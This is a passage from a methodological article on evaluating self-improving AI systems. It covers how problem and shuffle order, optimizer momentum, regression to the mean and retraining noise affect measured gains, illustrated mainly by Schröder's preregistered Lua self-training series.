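A different method ranks first in each problem order. SkillOpt, which edits a skill document and keeps an edit if it raises the score on validation cases, looks excellent in the original order and harmful in the reversed one. SkillBoost shows the opposite pattern. It also tests its edits, but adds a rule against making earlier cases worse. Consolidated Memory activates a rule only after two episodes have suggested it, which may be why its results vary less.

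Lin and colleagues conclude that the path of learning depends on order. They are probably right, but they report no repeated runs in the same order, so some of the differences could come from chance in how the updates were written and accepted, which matched seeds don't remove. Chance variation at test time appears too small to explain the largest differences. When they tested one fixed SkillBoost document 50 times on each of two episodes, the standard deviations of its gain were 0.9 and 0.5 points, compared with a range of 9.5 points across orders for SkillOpt.

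EASE gives a more reassuring result. Xiong and Tan ran it on six orders of the same 120 ALFWorld tasks, and its success rate varied by at most 3.3 points. This is a useful check on robustness, but it covers only EASE. With the three models used in its training, EASE's lead on ALFWorld over the strongest rival was 3.4 to 5.0 points, not much more than the variation from order. Showing that the lead is stable would require running the rival on the same six orders.

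### How order affects weight updates

When training changes a model's weights, order matters even if the system gets exactly the same examples. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error on that batch. Plain gradient descent applies each gradient once and then discards it. Most language-model training uses an optimizer with a memory, which applies a running average of recent gradients instead. In the simplest version, called momentum, each step does two things:

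*m* becomes *βm* + (1 − *β*)*g*

weights become weights − *ηm*

where *g* is the current gradient, *m* is the running average, *η* is the learning rate, and *β* is often 0.9. A gradient therefore takes effect gradually. By the end of *K* steps, the gradient from step *r* has had this share of its full effect:

1 − *β*^(*K* − *r* + 1)

After 16 steps with *β* = 0.9, the first batch has had 81.5 percent of its effect and the last batch has had 10 percent. The rest arrives in later steps if training continues, but it is lost if the round ends there and the next one starts with a new optimizer.

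Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, considers training with only two batches, A and B. To a first approximation, plain gradient descent subtracts *η*(*g*_A + *g*_B) in either order. Momentum gives the earlier batch a weight of 0.19 and the later one 0.10, so swapping them changes the result by 0.09*η*(*g*_A − *g*_B). The effect of order is proportional to the square of the learning rate, which is tiny, under plain gradient descent, but to the learning rate itself under momentum.

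Sweeney checked this by repeatedly training from one saved state with the same examples in different orders. In theory, the variance between orders grows with the fourth power of the learning rate for plain gradient descent and with the square for gradient descent with momentum. The measured powers were 4.00 and 2.00. For AdamW, which uses momentum and also scales each weight's updates separately, the power was 1.83.

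In a long round this matters less, because only the last few dozen batches are noticeably short of their full effect. With *β* = 0.9, the missing effect adds up to about nine steps. That is 1 percent of a 900-step round but 10 percent of a 90-step round, which is about the length Xu and colleagues used. Restarting AdamW in every round can give early batches even more influence, because AdamW scales up its running average at first to make up for starting at zero. Many training programs counteract this by starting with a very low learning rate.

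### Twenty-five shuffles on each side

Sweeney also tested whether shuffle noise can reverse a practical comparison. He fine-tuned a language model with one billion weights on two data mixtures, one split equally between mathematics and code and the other split 70/30. He used 25 shuffles of each mixture, with 512 AdamW steps per run, and measured the loss, or prediction error, on held-out text. The last column shows how often a comparison with one shuffle per mixture had the opposite sign from the average.

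| Learning rate | Average gap in loss | Standard deviation between shuffles | Opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% |

At the highest learning rate, a single shuffle per side identified the better mixture only slightly more often than chance. With 25 shuffles per side, the better mixture was clear only at the lowest rate. By the earlier formula for the number of runs, reliably detecting the difference would take about 8 shuffles per side at the lowest rate, 65 at the middle rate and 174 at the highest.

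The gaps in loss were very small, so the test doesn't show that order can overturn a large improvement. The test also used ordinary fine-tuning, where the examples are fixed beforehand, and a self-training loop could magnify the effect from round to round. A self-training loop also has two orders to randomise. The order seed controls the order of problems across rounds, and the training seed normally determines the order of training examples within a round.

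### Designing an experiment with several orders

The researcher with the word problems can generate her shuffled problem orders before the first run, save each one as a list of problem identifiers, and use the same lists in every arm. She can then compare the arms on each order.

With a fixed number of runs, she has to choose between more orders and more repetitions of each order. With *O* orders and *R* runs per order,

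variance of an arm's average score = *σ*²_order/*O* + *σ*²_run/(*O* × *R*)

Suppose both standard deviations are 3 points and she can afford six runs per arm. Two orders with three runs each, as in Ye and colleagues' shuffled arms, give a standard error of 2.4 points. Six orders with one run each give 1.7. Using a new order for every run therefore gives the best estimate of the average, but it can't separate the effect of order from other luck. If she also wants to measure the order effect, three orders with two runs each are a reasonable compromise. The cost isn't prohibitive for web agents, since Ye and colleagues estimate about $25 for a pass through WebArena with GPT-5-mini, or roughly $150 per arm for six runs.

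She can also balance the orders instead of leaving them entirely to chance. Her stream has five blocks of 100 problems, A to E. Five runs with the orders ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD put every block in every position exactly once, so average difficulty across the runs is the same in each round. But each block still follows the same block in most of the runs, so rotation won't reveal an effect of seeing B straight after A. Another option, which needs fewer runs, is to pair each random order with its reverse, which cancels any steady drift in difficulty.

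Each order also needs a control arm that doesn't learn, such as a memory agent with its memory switched off. For a model whose weights change, the iteration-zero solve rates on the stream problems are enough, because they predict the curve an unchanged model would produce in any order.

Lin and colleagues' results show why this arm matters. To measure forgetting, they tested agents on a skill, let them learn unrelated things, and then tested them on the same skill again. The agent that never updated its notes had nothing to forget, but it still did worse the second time in 23.6 percent of cases. SkillBoost did worse in 21.3 percent, which would have looked like evidence of frequent forgetting without the comparison.

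The main measurement should come from held-out problems at checkpoints, not from the stream. Lin and colleagues test each agent before learning and after each of five updates. Each time, they copy its notes and test the agent with the copy on held-out episodes, so the test can't add anything to the originals. They also repeat the test with the notes switched off. If the score doesn't fall, the notes didn't cause the improvement.

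### When the order is part of the method

Someone who deliberately trains from easy to hard could object that random orders test a different method, since a training program that controls its own problems has no reason to shuffle them. The objection is fair when the experimenter chooses the order, as in most loops that update weights. It is weaker for an agent that serves users because, as Ye and colleagues point out, people may submit requests in any order.

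The experimenter can make order a factor in the design by running both self-training and the comparison arm with the curriculum and with random orders, then testing all four combinations on the same held-out problems. If self-training beats the comparison arm by 8 points with the curriculum and by 3 with random orders, the curriculum adds 5 points to the advantage of self-training. If both arms gain equally from the curriculum, the curriculum is useful for training, but its benefit is not evidence for self-training. The 5-point figure depends on four averages instead of two, so measuring it as precisely as an ordinary difference between arms takes twice as many runs per combination.

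ReasoningBank's WebArena results have nearly this form, although the scores come from the task stream itself. Memory raised the score by 1.5 points in the usual order and lowered it by 4.5 points in the shuffled orders, so its effect was 6 points better in the usual order. The 1.5-point gain was not significant. Even if it had been, a paper that reported only the usual order could claim the gain only for tasks that arrive in that order.

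A curriculum also has to be practical to build. The experimenter can sort the training problems by the untrained model's solve rates, as long as she counts the compute used to measure them and gives the comparison arm the same sorted list. She should also test the reverse order, since putting hard problems first did better in Wei and colleagues' tests. Nobody designed a benchmark's numbering as a curriculum, so she should disclose it if her method depends on that order.

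## A preregistered series that combined the controls

Schröder's *The Frontier Must Grow* applies most of the controls described so far to a single self-training loop. The loop passed the test that Schröder had set in advance. One of its three gains then disappeared under further controls, which also left open whether repeating the loop had helped.

### The loop

The task is to predict what a short Lua program will print. In each round, Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, reads sections of the Lua manual and writes programs. The Lua interpreter runs each program to get the correct answer. The model then predicts the output four times without writing reasoning. If at least one prediction is wrong, the program joins a growing pool of training data. A program that the model predicts correctly 90 percent of the time still has a 34 percent chance of joining (1 − 0.9⁴), so the pool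 includes some programs that the model usually predicts correctly.

Training restarts from the original weights in every round and uses the whole pool, which holds 300 programs in round one, 900 in round two and 2,100 in round three. The model also trains on the answers to programs it has never predicted correctly, whereas many loops keep only the model's own correct solutions. Schröder ran the three rounds four times, changing only the seed.

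### A success rule fixed in advance

Schröder wrote down the design and the rule for success before the series began, a practice known as *preregistration*. Someone who picks the rule after seeing the scores can choose, perhaps without noticing, the one test that the data happen to pass. A launch record also fixed the software versions, settings and seeds, and Schröder dated every later deviation.

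The rule compares each version of the model with the one before it on the same 889 problems. A step holds if wins outnumber losses and the one-sided sign test gives a p-value below 0.05. A run succeeds if all three of its steps hold, and the series succeeds if at least three of the four runs do.

An earlier experiment shows why the rule applies to each run separately. Its rule pooled the runs, and the experiment passed with 66 wins and 4 losses in the first round, 16 and 1 in the second, and 25 and 3 in the third. But each round's gain came from a single run, so the result didn't show that any run had improved more than once.

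Preregistration doesn't help if the planned comparison is the wrong one. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), a study of models that repair structured workflows, preregistered a comparison between round two and iteration zero. The model solved 57 of 128 problems at iteration zero, 128 after round one and 126 after round two. The planned comparison shows a gain of 53.9 percentage points, but the whole gain came from round one, and round two would have failed under Schröder's rule.

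Researchers can explore freely before preregistering, as long as they use new data for the preregistered test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) first used three seeds to study how the number of selection problems affects a loop that rewrites its own instructions. The model that proposed new instructions also received failures from those problems, so a larger set both gave the model more information and made the test more reliable. The preregistered follow-up removed this confound and used new test problems and eight new seeds. The loop's own final score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection problems and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

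### A separate examiner

In Schröder's series, a separate program called the examiner tests the model. After each round, the training program sends it the new weights and a list of the programs used for training and development. The examiner runs every version itself, drops exam problems that match a listed program, generates one greedy answer to each of the rest, and reports only totals. It dropped one problem from one run's comparisons.

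The loop scored each new version on 400 development problems and accepted it if the score rose. All twelve new versions met this criterion.

Before the series, the examiner also tested the untrained model twice. The model got the same 12 problems right both times, so luck in sampling can't explain any later difference between two versions.

### Four successes out of four

All twelve steps held, and the largest p-value was 0.0015. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 889 (888 for the trained versions in run 3). The last two columns describe the gain from round two to round three, in percentage points.

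| Run | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Third-round gain | Lower limit, clustered by template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 92 | 138 | 192 | 6.1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 131 | 181 | 225 | 4.9 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 12 | 118 | 169 | 241 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 121 | 187 | 218 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

The 889 problems come from only 25 templates, and the sign test does not account for this. With errors clustered by template, the first two steps still held in every run. The third step held in two runs under the one-sided limits in the table, but only in run 3 under the usual two-sided interval. Run 1 gained more than run 4 but has a lower limit below zero, because its gains were less evenly spread over the templates. If the registered rule had used clustered errors, the series would have failed.

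### A fresh exam

The exam had two weaknesses. First, Schröder had used it in three earlier series, and each new design drew on the previous results, which risks adaptive overfitting even when each series is preregistered separately. Of the thirteen registered tests Schröder lists in the four series, this was the only one to meet a rule applied run by run. Second, the exam consisted entirely of problems that the untrained model had failed in four sampled attempts.

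Schröder therefore had the examiner draw a new exam of 2,340 problems from 78 templates, without regard to the untrained model's answers. The table shows the results, including three control arms discussed below. Each figure for a trained model is an average over four runs.

| Model | Training programs | Correct on the fresh exam |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 8.3% |
| After round 1 | 300 | 8.7% |
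| After round 2 | 900 | 13.8% |
| After round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7% |
| Round 3 data, new training seed | 2,100 | 16.9% |
| Single fit | 900 | 12.4% |
| Single fit | 2,100 | 14.6% |

Round one gained 0.4 points, with a 95 percent interval of −1.6 to 2.3. Round two added 5.0 points (2.6 to 7.9) and round three added 2.9 (1.1 to 5.0). These intervals allow for variation between templates and between runs. The follow-up failed its own registered rules because the first round's gain did not hold in any run. But the third round's gain now held in three of the four runs with clustered errors, so the new exam strengthened the evidence for that round while removing the first round's gain.

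### Regression to the mean

The first exam exaggerated the first round's gain partly because of *regression to the mean*. When an experimenter selects problems for their extreme results, some of those results are due to luck, so a new measurement tends to be less extreme.

If the untrained model solves a problem 20 percent of the time, it will fail four times in a row with probability 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. Out of 1,000 such problems, about 410 would enter an exam made up of problems the model failed all four times. If the model tries those 410 again without any training, it will get about 82 right, even though it had appeared unable to solve any of them.

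Schröder's retest of the untrained model gave only 12 correct answers because it used greedy decoding. A model with a 20 percent chance of giving the right answer may have a 50 percent chance of giving one particular wrong answer, and greedy decoding will usually give that wrong answer on every run. Training shifts these probabilities, so some near misses become correct and some correct answers become wrong.

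On the fresh exam, accuracy after round one fell by 37.1 points on the 194 problems that the untrained model had solved and rose by 3.8 points on the 2,146 it had missed. That meant about 72 fewer correct answers in the first group and about 82 more in the second, so the total hardly changed. On the first exam there were only 12 correct answers to lose, so nearly all the changes counted as gains.

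Schröder concludes that the first round's gain was largely due to this selection. Selection explains the missing losses but not all the wins. If 3.8 percent of the missed problems on the first exam had become correct, each run would have won about 33 of them, but the average was 106. The first exam may have contained templates that were easier to learn, or the design may have become fitted to it over the earlier series. The fresh exam includes the old templates, so comparing scores on those templates alone would help separate the two explanations.

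An experimenter who selects problems by difficulty can avoid regression to the mean by measuring the starting solve rates again after selection, as Xu and colleagues did for their mid-difficulty problems.

### Retraining on identical data

To measure how much two models differ through training randomness alone, Schröder trained another model on each run's final training set with a new seed. The new models averaged 16.9 percent and the originals 16.7 percent, which met Schröder's preregistered equivalence margin.

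The individual pairs agreed less well. In the first pair, the retrained model won 87 problems and lost 57 (p = 0.0077). That met the registered rule for improvement in a single step, even though the retrained model and the original had learned from the same data. In the last pair, the retrained model won 35 problems and lost 55. Under the same test in the other direction, the original would have counted as better, with a p-value of about 0.02.

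The sign test goes wrong here because it assumes that discordant problems are independent. Each pair had 90 to 144 discordant problems, so if they were independent, the difference between wins and losses would have a standard deviation of about 9 to 12. The four observed differences were 30, 14, −8 and −20. Their standard deviation is 22, though four pairs give only a rough estimate.

At each of the twelve significant steps in the first result, the new model answered more of those problems than the one before it, but the data from the new round may not have caused the improvement, because a new seed alone can produce a significant difference. The evidence for the procedure comes from the averages over four runs on the fresh exam.

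In round three, the models failed 14 to 30 percent of the problems that their predecessors had solved on the first exam, even though they had trained on all the same data and more. Schröder attributes most of this apparent forgetting to noise from retraining.

### Equal data without iteration

More rounds also meant more training data, so the rise from 8.7 to 16.7 percent doesn't show that iterating helped. In the single-fit arm, the untrained model wrote and selected all 2,100 programs, and Schröder trained the model on them once. This arm also had four runs and scored 14.6 percent, 2.1 points less than the iterated models. The registered interval for the difference was −0.2 to 4.6 points.

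Each iterated model beat its paired single-fit model, by 48, 28, 39 and 80 problems. A *t*-test that treats each pair as one observation gives an interval of about 0.6 to 3.6 points. Schröder's interval, which allows only for variation between templates, is 0.2 to 4.0 points. Both intervals are above zero, but the registered interval, which allows for variation between pairs and between templates, includes zero. A benefit from iterating is therefore plausible but unproven.

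The comparison matched the amount of data but not the computation. Three rounds took 825 training steps and the single fit took 525. The extra 300 steps trained the earlier models that wrote and selected the data, so the final models had equally long training. Finding suitable programs also became harder as the models improved. In round one, 84 to 93 percent of the programs tested produced at least one wrong prediction, but by round three only about half did. At those rates, the three rounds needed roughly 3,600 candidate programs and the single fit about 2,400.

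With the same budget, the single-fit arm could have trained on about 50% more programs. Going from 900 to 2,100 programs raised its score by 2.2 points. If that trend continued, the extra programs would add about 1 point, or half of the lead.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger benefit from iterating. The model writes specifications for programs and then tries to write programs that meet them, and a formal verifier accepts only provably correct solutions. With 1,000 generated specifications in total, the model scored 21.0 percent on 274 test problems after one round and 42.3 percent after five rounds of 200. With 4,000 specifications, the score rose from 28.0 to 46.9 percent.

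In that experiment, however, the model also practised on the test problems, and every extra round gave it new attempts at them. A comparison arm that iterated on the test problems alone reached 34.5 percent, which is better than one round with 4,000 generated specifications. Repeated practice on the test problems may therefore account for much of the benefit.

Comparing training sets of equal size can also test whether a loop's method of selecting examples helps. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* compares 15,607 training examples chosen for well-structured reasoning with the same number drawn at random. The preregistered prediction was that selection would raise the score by more than 2 points, but the scores were 69.5 and 69.0 percent. Schröder's series has no arm with randomly chosen programs, so it doesn't show whether choosing programs that the model gets wrong is better than choosing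 at random.

### Self-made and correct labels

Schröder's series can't show how well a model learns from its own judgements, because the interpreter supplied every answer. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested this with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one repeatedly. Training then made the solutions the model had usually judged correct more likely than those it had usually judged wrong. In the correct-label arm, the answer key replaced the model's judgements.

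The table gives accuracy for Gemma 3 4B, a model about the size of Schröder's. The training puzzles had two or three people, except in the second stage of the two-stage version, where they had four or five. The test puzzles had two to eight people.

| Training | Model's own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| One round | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Two stages, easier puzzles first | 44.8% | 53.3% |
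| Three rounds | 44.1% | – |

In both matched comparisons, training on the model's own labels produced 62 percent of the gain from training on correct labels. Qi and colleagues describe a persistent gap of about 8 to 13 points, but they measure it from 53.3 percent, the result after two stages with correct labels. The upper end of that range therefore compares two stages with correct labels to a single self-labelled round. The gap is 5.9 points when one round with correct labels is compared to one self-labelled round.

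The evidence that a third self-labelled round helped is weak. The researchers trained four versions from one second-round model that had scored 43.3 percent, each with a different confidence threshold for labels. The four versions scored 44.1, 42.5, 40.4 and 42.6 percent. Three did worse than the second-round model, and the reported result is the best of the four.

A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, came closer to the correct-label arm. It rose from 47.5 to 52.8 percent by revising its solutions in response to its own criticism, compared with 53.6 percent with correct labels, but the revisions took considerably more computation. All these averages use four evaluation seeds, so the error estimates don't include variation between training runs. The amount of training data could also differ between arms, because the model discards solutions that it can't confidently classify as correct or incorrect.

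### Limits of the series

Schröder's positive result covers one type of task, one small model and three rounds. The improvement is also limited to answers given without written reasoning. When the untrained model could first work through the program in writing, it got at least 47.3 percent of the fresh exam right, nearly three times the trained models' score without reasoning.

A separate experiment with a 27-billion-parameter agent found no gain after two rounds. The first round had seemed to help, but the untrained model's score came from an older version of the server software, which cut some of the model's attempts short. When Schröder repeated the baseline on the newer version, the trained model no longer beat it. The untrained agent already solved about nine tasks in ten, so the test could have missed a small improvement.

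The examiner was independent of the training program, but Schröder operated both. The examiner signs its reports with a secret key, which stops the training program from forging a result but doesn't let outsiders check one. Schröder published the first exam, the trained weights and a second implementation of the examiner. When run on the original server software, the second implementation gave the same verdict on all twelve steps. Outsiders can therefore regrade the first result, or repeat the whole series in about 12 hours on one high-end processor.

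They can't do the same for the fresh exam, because Schröder released only its totals and withheld the problems and the program that generated them. Readers therefore have to trust Schröder for the series' most informative figures, the rise from 8.3 to 16.7 percent and the 14.6 percent for the single fit. Keeping the problems secret leaves them usable for later experiments, but an outside examiner could have checked the scores without revealing the problems.

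The fresh exam also resembles the training material. It reuses the old templates, and the median exam program has a token overlap of 54 percent with its most similar training program (the percentage of distinct tokens across the two programs that appear in both). No exam problem exactly matched a training program, so the gain isn't simple copying. However, the exam doesn't test how well the models predict very different Lua programs.
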